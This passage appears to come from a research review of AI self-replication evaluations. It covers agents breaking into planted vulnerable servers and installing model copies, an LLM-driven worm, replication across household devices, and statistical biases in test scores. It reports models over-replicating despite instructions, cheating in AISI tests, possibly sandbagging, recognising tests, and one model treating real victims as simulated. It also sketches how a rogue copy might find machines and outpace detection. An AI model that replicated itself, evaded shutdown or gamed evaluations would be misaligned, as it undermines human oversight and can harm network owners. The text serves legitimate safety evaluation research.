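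The simulated users in that study reviewed work such as web apps and documents. In a phishing test, a simulated user that accepted broken work would type a password into a page as poor as the one METR's agent made. If the simulated user favoured one agent, any comparison between models would be less reliable. This could happen, for example, if the model playing the victim came from the same developer as one of the attackers.

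The surest check is to repeat part of the test with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This is straightforward when the person plays a customer or a sales representative. When the person plays a phishing victim, the evaluator has to get consent without putting them on guard. Participants could consent to a long test period, knowing that a test will come but not which message it will be. Harvard does something similar in its security training, telling people to expect one simulated phishing email a month. However, its rules exclude messages more sophisticated than those people typically receive. They also exclude direct impersonation of the university's own services, which would have ruled out the fake login page in METR's task.

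## Tests that replace buying computing power with direct access

Many of the best-known results on AI replication come from tests in which the agent didn't have to sign up for a service, pay or persuade anyone. The researchers gave the agent a machine, put it in charge of a cluster, or placed a weakly protected computer within its reach. These tests cover only deployment, one of the eight steps in buying computing power. They are therefore good evidence of whether an agent can install a working copy, but weak evidence of whether it could get a machine to install it on.

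### A machine in exchange for a password

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 open-weight models with the same scaffolding. They chose open-weight models mainly because an agent that reaches its model through a developer's API can't make an independent copy. If the developer turned the model off, the original and the copy would both stop.

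Each agent ran in a container, a sealed-off software environment that behaves much like a separate machine. Its instructions were to replicate itself in a second container and included an ID and a secret. The agent had to exchange these for a token at a login service, then use the token to request the second container, which came with its own data-centre processor.

The login service was 189 lines of code that imitated how programs log in to Google Cloud. The agent had to send two web requests in the right order, which was slightly harder than being given direct access to a machine. But a real customer has to register before logging in, and Pan and colleagues had already registered the agent. The agent also didn't have to pay a bill, raise a quota or pass an identity check.

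The agent then had to copy its files, install the necessary software, and start both the model and the scaffolding. An attempt succeeded only if both programs ran in the new container and the copy answered a greeting. Larger models had two hours and smaller ones 40 minutes.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The best two, built on Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, each succeeded seven times. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which can run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times. With only ten attempts, seven successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

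OpenAI had found little replication ability in stronger models, and Pan and colleagues suspect that its tests failed to bring out what those models could do. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed. Pan's agents had a project folder with scripts for starting their own model, so they mostly had to find the right script and run it with the right settings. The researchers made this somewhat harder by leaving necessary packages off the installation list. In separate tests, some agents replicated onto machines with missing tools, restricted network access or too little disk space.

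### A cluster that makes the copies

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* went further and gave its agents control of a running Kubernetes cluster, along with its manuals and past logs. In one setting, the agent had to keep a service's response time below 50 milliseconds as demand rose and fell. The paper defines self-replication as copying the model's weights, code and software onto other machines, but the replication step in this setting was a single command to raise the number of replicas, which the cluster's software then carried out.

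Claude and GPT-4o passed this step even though their developers hold the weights, so passing doesn't mean the agent copied its own model. In the main results for this setting, every model added replicas in at least 70% of trials.

Overuse, or how often an agent made more replicas than the task needed, is the more informative measure. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Claude Sonnet 4 both completed the task every time, but Qwen made more replicas than needed in all ten trials, for a total of 66, while Claude made 20 in total and never more than needed. The paper's headline finding that over half of the 21 models tended towards "uncontrolled" replication refers to overuse.

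In a variation, the researchers told agents not to use cluster resources while still asking them to fix the overload. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped adding replicas, and o4-mini's rate of adding them fell from 90% to 20%. Claude Sonnet 4 still added replicas in every trial. Because the two instructions conflicted, the results show which one each model prioritized.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a similar test. The agents again worked on a Kubernetes cluster and had to recognise a reason to replicate, such as sustained high load or a shortage of resources. Both tests mainly measure propensity to replicate, so it makes sense to remove the difficulty of getting a machine. Otherwise, an agent inclined to replicate but unable to rent a server would look the same as one with no such inclination. But the results provide almost no evidence about whether the agent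 could replicate outside the cluster.

### Servers built to be broken into

An agent that breaks into someone else's server doesn't need a cloud account or a bank card. Air and colleagues tested this at Palisade. Most of their runs used two containers on one server with graphics processors. One container held the agent, and the other held the target, a web application the researchers had written with a single, fairly easy flaw.

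The prompt named the target and gave its address. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to get a login for the machine, copy the model files there (about 119 gigabytes for the largest model), and start the model. A run counted as a success if the copied model answered requests. In the standard runs, the copy didn't have to attack anything.

The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
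|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 25 | 0 |
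| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 16 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, because those sit on their developers' servers and the models would first have to steal them. Opus 4.6's 81% is therefore the rate at which it installed someone else's model on a machine it had broken into.

The rise from 6% to 81% is the clearest evidence here that agents have become better at deployment, since Anthropic's three models faced the same target and installation job within nine months. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, so its problem was installing the copy. The models in the table are no longer the strongest, so a current one would probably do better than 81%.

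Comparisons between the developers are less reliable. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B both scored 33%, but GPT-5.4 did the whole job in one session, while Qwen handed the copying to a second agent and had a smaller model to copy. GPT-5.4 also refused in 46 of its 82 runs.

Air and colleagues then tried a chain of attacks across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine. The model broke into the second, copied itself there and started the copy, which attacked the third machine, and so on. The last copy was running after 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help.

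The researchers had set up all the machines, which came from three cloud companies. Renting them for that long would cost roughly $15–27 at the prices Air and colleagues quote for these processors, so money was a small part of what the researchers supplied. An agent trying to rent the same machines would need accounts with all three companies, or enough quota at one of them.

The researchers also gave the next target the same name on every machine, so one prompt worked throughout the chain. Each copy had only one target, so the chain shows that a copy can make another copy, but not that the population can grow. It is also a single demonstration with no success rate. In the container tests with the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the researchers restarted saved copies against new targets, and the success rate was 9% at the second attack and 6% at the third.

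### A worm that chooses its targets

Palisade's agents never had to look for a machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) included that search on a small scale. It tested a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to another. Traditional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, but this one used an open-weight language model to work out an attack for each machine it found.

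The researchers built an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. They planted common flaws on the machines and released the worm from one starting point. It then ran for seven days without help, and they repeated the experiment 15 times.

On average, the worm gained high-level access to 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62%. The longest line of descent reached seven generations. The paper also states that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities the worm had identified.

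The model ran on a single graphics processor, and Guan and colleagues compensated for the model's limits with elaborate scaffolding. The scaffolding divided an attack into phases, recorded what the worm had learned, and gave the model technical guidance when needed. The worm could also read public security advisories, which helped it exploit three flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Palisade used general-purpose scaffolding, so the two studies differ in both how much help the model got and what it had to do.

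Guan and colleagues stress that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the worm runs on stolen computing power. The daily cost *c*, used earlier to discuss starting money, is therefore close to zero. The difficulty is keeping the machines the worm has taken. The experiment doesn't measure how well the worm could keep them against defenders, because the researchers deliberately left out features for hiding its activity.

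### Television boxes and emulated devices

All of these tests assume that a copy needs at least one machine with a powerful processor. In their post *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic asked whether household devices would be enough. They warn that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on products such as smart ovens and cheap Android television boxes.

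The warning is based on three experiments. In one, a model with 9 billion parameters tried to get another model running on nine types of hardware and succeeded on eight. The hardware ranged from a small hobbyist board to a PC with a powerful gaming graphics card, according to *Claude团队又搞事*, a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

In the same report, agents did better when given notes from earlier attempts. When an agent got stuck, the scaffolding started a new one with the previous agent's error logs and debugging notes. The success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, with no further training. Access to Claude Opus 4.8 as an adviser didn't help, apparently because the small model couldn't form useful questions. Most replication tests wipe the agent's memory before each run, so they may underestimate a system whose copies can learn from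 each other's failures.

For the second experiment, Zhou and Freeman bought 15 real television boxes at about $55 each and split a model with 26 billion parameters across them. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day, so an agent would need about a month to write a million tokens. The researchers installed the model themselves, so the experiment tested whether the boxes could run it, not whether an agent could gain access to them.

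Only the third experiment tested spreading. Eight cloud machines ran software that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall that kept them off the internet. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, had to find each device, get in, copy the files to it, start a model and launch the next generation. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that no other open-weight model in the test completed the full cycle.

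The imitation devices were easy to get into because each had an open port that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success. The Dispute Index also reports that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. GLM-5.2 installed a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, on them.

No single experiment therefore had a model that ran on a household device and directed its own spread. One small model could set up another on unfamiliar hardware, a larger one could run very slowly on television boxes, and a stronger one could spread a weaker one from outside. Zhou and Freeman expect models of up to 30 billion parameters to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. That would help combine these abilities in one model, although a small model would still have to run fast enough on the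 devices to be useful. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes the authors as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

### What counts as a copy

The success rates can't be ranked against each other, partly because each test had its own standard for a copy:

| Test | What had to work | Which model the copy ran on | Did it have to spread further? |
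|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | A model and an agent that answered a greeting | The agent's own | No |
| *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, load balancing | One more replica on the cluster | Whatever the cluster started | No |
| Air and colleagues | A model that answered requests | Qwen, including in the Claude and GPT runs | Only in the chain runs |
| Guan and colleagues | A separate agent that could attack other machines | A local copy on machines with a suitable processor; elsewhere, a copy on another infected machine | Yes |
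| Zhou and Freeman, imitation devices | A small model, followed by the next generation | Llama 3.1 8B, with GLM-5.2 in control | Yes |

These differences affect how easily someone could stop the copies. Pan's successful copies could survive the loss of the original. Many of the worm's copies depend on other infected machines, because a small device has to send its questions to one with a graphics processor. If defenders cleaned up the machines with graphics processors, the worm could no longer reason on the others. In the test with imitation devices, turning off the server that ran GLM-5.2 would have stopped the spread. Zhou and Freeman's concern about a replicator with no central off switch applies to a future system in which the devices can run the controlling model themselves.

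### What remains unknown about obtaining machines

For an agent that already has a suitable machine, deployment is no longer the obstacle it was for METR's agents in 2023. Some attempts still fail after the handoff to a second agent, and Air and colleagues attribute most of these failures to slow file transfers or to the agent running out of context, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once.

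The chance of finding a suitable machine is much less certain. Suppose a copy can examine *n* machines before someone shuts it down. A share *v* of them have enough hardware and a flaw that it can exploit, and it manages to break in and install a copy on a fraction *d* of those. On average, it then makes

*n* × *v* × *d*

new copies. The population grows only if this number is above one.

Opus 4.6 had a *d* of 81% against Palisade's easy target. But the researchers set *v* themselves by building a target with a flaw and a suitable processor, so the agent didn't have to search. If, for illustration, one in 10,000 reachable servers were suitable, an agent with the same *d* would have to examine about 12,300 servers to make one copy. Air and colleagues cite a median time of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. To replace itself within that time, the copy would have to examine about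 51 servers an hour. An ordinary scanning program could do this easily, but a language model that reasoned about each server separately might not.

Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with graphics processors is probably the main obstacle to replication in the wild. The worm experiment is the best evidence on how an agent might search for them, but its network was small and the researchers had planted the flaws. Household devices are far more numerous and often badly protected, so *v* could be much higher for them, but each has little computing power. According to 量子位, the researchers estimated that a botnet of 2 million such devices would have about the computing power of 40 H100 processors. At the prices Palisade quotes, renting 40 H100s would cost $100–160 an hour.

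That comparison makes buying computing power look attractive for any agent that can get an account and some money, but none of these five lines of research tests whether an agent can get them.

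## How the replacements change measured difficulty

When an evaluator supplies an account or a machine, the agent skips a step at which some attempts would have failed. The score therefore usually overstates the agent's chance of replicating in reality. The more often the agent would have failed at that step, the larger the overstatement. Faulty imitations, poor tools and short time limits instead make an agent look less able than it is.

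### The chain formula

Suppose replication takes *n* steps in a fixed order. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the agent's chance of completing the first step, and let each later *p*<sub>i</sub> be its chance of completing step *i* once it has completed every step before it. Its chance of completing the whole chain is

P = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>n</sub>

The steps don't have to be independent, because each *p* already takes the earlier steps into account.

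If the evaluator supplies a step, the agent can't fail at it, so the test measures the product of the agent's chances at the other steps. That product is P divided by the supplied step's original *p*. If the agent would have opened a cloud account one time in twenty, the score is 20 times too high.

These factors multiply. Suppose an agent would get an email address 80% of the time, then a phone number 50% of the time, then a working card 10% of the time. It would get all three only 4% of the time, so supplying them makes its score 25 times too high.

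### Palisade's runs from a later start

Palisade's records allow a rough estimate of this effect. Its agents had to break into a machine before copying a model onto it, and Air and colleagues counted how many runs reached each of eight milestones. Dividing the number of working copies by the number of runs that gained administrator access estimates what the success rate would have been if the agents had started with that access.

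| Model | Runs without a refusal | Gained administrator access | Working copies | Success from the break-in | Success from administrator access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 19% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 13% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 | 12 | 33% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 29 | 81% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |

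Qwen3.6-27B's score rises by a factor of 1.7, while Opus 4's stays the same because Opus 4 broke in every time. The bias depends on the model as well as the step, so an evaluator can't correct it by applying the same discount to every score.

Measuring only from administrator access can also distort comparisons between models. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B tied at 33% over the whole task, but Qwen led by 22 points from administrator access. Chance could explain part of that lead, because each figure comes from only about 30 runs. Still, a reader who saw only the shorter test would probably conclude that Qwen was better at replicating.

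### When supplying one step changes the others

The recalculation assumes that later steps are unaffected, and in particular that the runs that never broke in would have done as well on those steps as the runs that did.

For Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, 17 of the 47 runs never gained administrator access. If Palisade had given them that access, anywhere from none to all of them might have succeeded, so the score could have been between 19% and 55%. The 30% estimate assumes they would have succeeded as often as the other 30 runs. For Opus 4.6, only one run is in doubt, and the range is 81% to 83%.

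Runs that get far may not be typical. Only nine Qwen3.5-122B-A10B runs copied the weights to the target, and all nine ended with a working copy. A score calculated from that point on would be 100% for Qwen and 83% for Opus 4.6. Nine runs is a small sample, and probably only Qwen's best runs got that far, whereas nearly all of Opus 4.6's did.

Supplying a step also saves the agent time and context for later steps. The provider may also be less likely to close a supplied cloud account than one the agent opened with invented details. In both cases the later steps are easier in the test than in reality, so the score is too high by a factor of more than 1/*p*.

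The overstatement is smaller than 1/*p* if the agent could have bypassed the supplied step. Some runs bypassed remote login at the second target in Palisade's chain experiments. Only 90 of 114 runs logged in remotely, but 107 gained administrator access, because the flaw let an agent run commands without logging in. Supplying the login would therefore have helped less than expected from its failure rate. Similarly, an agent that can't open a cloud account might steal one, in which case supplying an account helps less than expected from the agent's signup failures.

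### A check from another field

*CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a cybersecurity benchmark, provides an independent check on the formula. The agent has to find a flaw in a program, write an input that crashes the program, and repair the flaw. In a shorter version, the agent receives the crashing input and only has to make the repair.

If supplying the input didn't affect the repair, the score on the full task would equal the chance of finding a crash multiplied by the score on the shorter test.

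| Model and scaffold | Found a crash | Repaired a supplied one | Predicted for both | Measured for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 24.9% | 82.3% | 20.5% | 19.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 18.1% | 77.4% | 14.0% | 10.6% |
| Sonnet 4.5, OpenHands | 9.3% | 68.9% | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, Codex | 30.2% | 58.5% | 17.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 29.6% | 77.6% | 23.0% | 22.6% |

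The predictions are quite good. They are off by at most 3.4 points, although that error makes Sonnet 4.5's predicted score about a third too high. Four of the five predictions are too high, probably in part because every run had the same limit of $10 and 90 minutes, so agents that had to find the flaw had less money and time left for the repair. The check is rough because agents often found a different flaw from the one in the shorter test.

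Supplying the first step, finding a crash, made Opus 4.5's score about four times higher. It also changed the ranking. GPT-5.2-Codex was the worst of the five models at repairing a supplied crash, but it did slightly better than Opus 4.5 on the full task because it was better at finding crashes.

### What a pass@10 score means

Some replication scores count an agent as successful if any of several attempts works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

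pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A pass@10 of 50% requires a per-attempt success rate, *p*, of only about 6.7%, since 0.933<sup>10</sup> is about 0.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families, but it could still have failed more than nine in ten attempts at a typical task in those families.

If a task family's score is an average over several tasks, a pass@10 of exactly 50% fits any average success rate per attempt from 6.7% to 50%. The rate would be 50% if the agent always solved half of the tasks and never solved the rest.

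The difference between one attempt and ten becomes very large over a chain of steps. Suppose there are four steps, each with a pass@10 of 50% and a 6.7% chance of success per attempt. An agent that gets one try at each step completes all four about once in 50,000 runs. With ten tries at each step and no penalty for failure, it succeeds about 6% of the time, still far below the 50% reported for each step.

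### When attempts are not independent

In a real signup, a failed attempt can spoil the next one if the provider recognises a repeat applicant. Let *b* be the chance that a failed attempt gets the agent blocked for good. The chance of getting an account within *k* tries becomes

*p* × (1 − *q*<sup>*k*</sup>) / (1 − *q*), where *q* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

Here *q* is the chance that an attempt fails but leaves the agent free to try again. With *p* at 6.7% and *b* at an illustrative 30%, ten tries produce an account about 19% of the time instead of 50%. A mock provider that keeps no data between runs effectively sets *b* to zero.

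Retrying can help little even when nobody is blocking the agent. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), a study of how agents recover from failures, ran 144 branches of agent tasks twice each, with an average success rate of 62.5%. If every branch had that same chance of success, about 14% would have failed both times, but 34% did. Of the 53 branches that failed on the first run, only four succeeded on the second. Some branches almost always succeeded and others almost always failed, so trying again mostly repeated the first result.

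An evaluator who applies the pass@*k* formula to an agent's average success rate will therefore tend to overestimate the benefit of retries. Running the ten attempts and counting the successes avoids that error, but it doesn't correct the error caused by a simulated provider that keeps no record of earlier attempts.

On the other hand, ten attempts may be far too few to represent an agent with many copies. If the agent made 1,000 attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and no provider linked them, it would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. A test with ten attempts would almost certainly record no successes.

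### Biases that lower scores

Faults in a simulated service can stop a capable agent. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* that a language model simulated AISI's cybersecurity challenges, and that runs often ended when the tested model couldn't solve a CAPTCHA or get a disposable email address. GPT-6 Astra also found a genuine bug in the CAPTCHA. Failing a broken CAPTCHA is poor evidence of whether an agent could solve a real one. The researchers had already given the simulating model extra tools for details it tended to get wrong, such as file fingerprints, and let it repair mistakes that the agent noticed.

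Rules against some routes to the goal also lower scores. In its cybersecurity tests, UK AISI counts a model as cheating when it leaves the task's scope or breaks the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates for five models, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. An agent trying to replicate would have no such rules, and a prohibited shortcut might be its best route.

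But these rates don't measure how many successes the rules removed, because some of the shortcuts would have failed, and some of the agents might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had been closed. If an agent cheats and nobody notices, its score goes up despite the rules.

Palisade was more permissive and counted runs as successes when an agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face. That is better for estimating whether an agent can replicate, because a copy made from downloaded weights works just as well. An evaluator testing file transfer would have had to exclude those runs and report a lower score.

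Counting refusals as failures would lower GPT-5.4's success rate in Palisade's tests from 33% to 15%, putting it behind Qwen3.6-27B, at 27%. Refusal rates also depend on details that have little to do with ability. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of runs against Palisade's first target, none against the second and 78% against the third. Air and colleagues suspected that the third target's name, which appeared in the prompt, made the model more likely to refuse.

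Weak tools lower scores too. On *CyberGym-E2E*, Sonnet 4.5 completed the full task about twice as often with Claude Code as with OpenHands. In METR's pilot, more than half of one agent's failures ended with the agent repeating the same actions. Kinniment and colleagues had set their models to always pick the most likely next word, which made runs easier to reproduce. They thought a small change to this setting might affect the repetition. Tools can also be too well matched to a test. One of the tasks METR used to improve its browsing tool, listing the day's most-read BBC articles, was also in the pilot.

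Limits on time and effort also affect measured difficulty. On one set of cybersecurity tasks, UK AISI allows five attempts of 2.5 million tokens each. The simulated challenges for GPT-6 Astra stopped after 200 turns. By then the model had tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, which Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues treat as a lower bound because some runs were still in progress at that point. A limit matters most for tasks that involve waiting. An agent copying a large model or watching for a provider's email might need several days but very few tokens, so a limit on hours would hinder it far more than a limit on tokens.

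### How often models recognise a test

A model that realises it is in a test may behave differently, which can raise or lower its score. On a capability test, it might lower its score by deliberately underperforming or raise it by exploiting the artificial environment. For propensity tests, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two beliefs the model may hold. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may act worse than it would in reality because it expects no harm to result, while one that thinks someone is testing its values may act better.

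Researchers measure how well models recognize tests partly by asking the models directly. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of records from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. It scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. Several newer models have since overtaken the top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, in general ability, so current models can probably recognize tests better.

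Those scores reflect writing style as well as recognition, because models of every family tended to judge conversations written by Claude as more like real use.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used a comparison that is harder for the test designer to pass. A model saw one simulated conversation and one real one, and had to say which looked more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the simulation half the time. GPT-5.5 chose it 1% of the time, Opus 4.8 2%, Sonnet 4.6 10% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%. The researchers then had the simulator write several versions of each message, improve them with feedback from the tested model, and send the most realistic. The rates rose to 6%, 7%, 26% and 23%, but the simulations were still easy to spot.

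Much of the difficulty of making a test look real may come from the task and not the simulation. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) took coding tasks that AISI staff had given to Claude Code and reran them in a simulated version of the tool. Models could barely distinguish these runs from the originals, and the best of them was right 62% of the time. Models recognized the simulation much more easily when it presented scenarios designed to tempt a model into sabotaging research. A test that asks an agent to copy itself onto another server has the same problem, however realistic its mock websites are, because few real users ask for that.

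Models also sometimes say, without being asked, that they may be in a test. Across the scenarios in the AISI case study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with reasoning. A pre-release version of Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases, respectively.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and read their reasoning. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its own actions were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in fewer than 10%. The researchers left Astra out of a separate set of experiments because they could not trust results from a model that so often recognised the simulation. Some of Astra's reasons were sound, such as the CAPTCHA bug, but others were wrong. In one case it miscounted the characters in a file fingerprint and took its own mistake for a fault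 in the simulation.

Counting such remarks misses models that notice a test but don't mention it. In the same scenarios, Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, but it identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of six open-weight models distinguished test prompts from real ones, though at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of it. The models weren't necessarily hiding anything, since a model can carry information about a prompt without using it. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat unprompted remarks as a lower bound on recognition, and success when asked as closer to an upper bound.

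None of these studies measured how recognising a test changes a model's replication score. In several capability tests, the evaluators told the model it was being tested. METR told its Claude agent that researchers were evaluating its abilities, and one version of Palisade's prompt described a safety evaluation with synthetic targets. Telling the model can reduce refusals, and a high score is still equally good evidence of skill if the agent did the work and didn't exploit the test. Deliberate underperformance is mainly a reason to doubt low scores, because an agent could pretend to be unable to install a model, whereas producing a working copy that answers requests requires the skill to do so.

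A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one, which is the more dangerous error. In an incident AISI disclosed in August 2026, Mythos 5 described the real people it was attacking as simulated. In later simulated reruns, it often continued the attack in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm a real person. An agent's belief that nothing is real may therefore affect what it does outside tests as well as in them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

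### Which biases matter more

Correcting the biases that lower a score can raise it only to 100%. If an agent installs a working copy in 80% of runs on a supplied account, perfect tools and unlimited time could raise its score by a factor of 1.25 at most. If it succeeds in 2% of runs, they could in principle raise its score by a factor of 50. Supplying a step inflates a score by a factor of 1/*p*, where *p* is the agent's chance of completing that step itself, and this factor grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

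Weak tools and short limits were therefore the bigger worry when agents scored close to zero, as METR's did in 2023. The supplied account matters more for an agent that scores 80% but could open an account itself only one time in ten. Its real chance of success is 10% of 80%, or 8%, and removing every bias that lowered its score would raise that only to 10%.

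## What critics and evaluators say about realism

Evaluators mostly defend simplified replication tests on the grounds that failures are informative. If an agent can't install a model on a server it has been given, it almost certainly can't rent a server and install the model there. Some critics think that easy targets make agents look more dangerous than they are. Others think that real obstacles are so weak, or so easy to avoid, that an agent's failure on a test of them is little comfort.

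### The rule-out argument

The argument from failure has three premises:

- Replication requires the task in the test, or something harder.
- The agent had good elicitation, meaning prompts, tools and training that bring out what the model can do.
- The agent is at least as capable as the ones people are worried about.

If all three hold and the agent still fails, it probably cannot replicate. Success is much weaker evidence that it can, because an agent that can do one necessary task may be unable to do the others.

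Suppose an evaluator initially thinks an agent has a 20% chance of being able to replicate. The table uses made-up pass rates and Bayes' rule to show how a test result would change that estimate.

| Test | Pass rate of agents that can replicate | Pass rate of agents that can't | Estimate after a failure | Estimate after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for most agents | 95% | 10% | 1% | 70% |
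| Easy for most agents | 95% | 60% | 3% | 28% |
| Easy, but with poor tools | 50% | 30% | 15% | 29% |

Passing the easy test barely changes the estimated chance that an agent can replicate, but failing lowers it from 20% to 3%. Tests of installing a model have probably become more like the easy test as agents have improved. With poor tools, even a failure is weak evidence, because half of the agents that could replicate would also fail.

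### Problems with the premises

The first premise holds for fewer tasks than METR's list of four abilities suggests. An agent that runs on stolen machines needs no income, and one with a borrowed account doesn't need to sign up. Failing at signup or at earning money therefore rules out only some routes to replication.

Avoiding shutdown is more likely to be a task that every route requires. In a 2024 forum post collected in *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*, METR researcher Hjalmar Wijk argued that tests of this skill could support a safety case. If an AI system clearly couldn't do the cybersecurity work needed to avoid being easily shut down, that would be fairly strong evidence that it posed no threat. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, objected that such a system could still do serious harm with the access its developer had given it. Wijk agreed that the claim was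 too broad and limited it to rogue agents operating independently.

Hardly any published replication test measures this skill, and the worm experiment by Guan and colleagues did not measure it either.

An agent that rents its own processors has to earn money. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video transcript from a careers nonprofit, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of its four runs. But at the prices Palisade quotes, $5,000 would rent an A100 processor for 104 to 208 days, so a real agent would have had months left to find a customer. The test therefore rules out quick income, but not income that takes months to earn.

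The second premise was doubtful in METR's 2023 pilot, given its crude browsing tool and the lack of any training for the tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks easier than real replication, yet said that their results could not rule out capable agents in the near future. A test result applies only to the agent tested, and the next model may be much better. Wijk wrote that evaluating models during training, or scaling them up in small steps, would be valuable so that a large jump in ability would not go unnoticed between tests.

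In Palisade's tests, the success rate rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6. A model's failure can quickly stop being good evidence about its successors, and a developer that had relied on the first result would have needed a new argument within a year.

### The criticism that test targets are too soft

Palisade's study drew the best-known criticism of these tests' realism in May 2026. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity expert not involved in the study, told *The Guardian* that the test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". Landymore reports in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that O'Reilly expected the outcome to look far less frightening in a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. Palisade's researchers had also planted the flaws that the agents exploited.

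O'Reilly thought the study was probably the first to show that an AI model could exploit flaws to copy itself onto a new server. But malware has copied itself between machines for decades, so he saw only the method as new.

Air and colleagues concede much of this, naming the search for vulnerable servers with graphics processors as probably the main obstacle in the wild. O'Reilly's criticism therefore applies more to the public warning than to the experiment. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told *The Guardian* that the world was "rapidly approaching" the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. The experiment supports part of that forecast by showing that agents can do the installation. But its longest demonstration covered four machines, all of which the researchers had set up, so it offers little evidence about spread to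 thousands.

O'Reilly also argued that the size of the models would give an attacker away. Landymore quotes him on the "noise" an agent would make by sending 100 gigabytes through a company network every time it hacked a new machine. On a connection of one gigabit per second, copying the 119-gigabyte model from Palisade's tests would take about 16 minutes at full speed.

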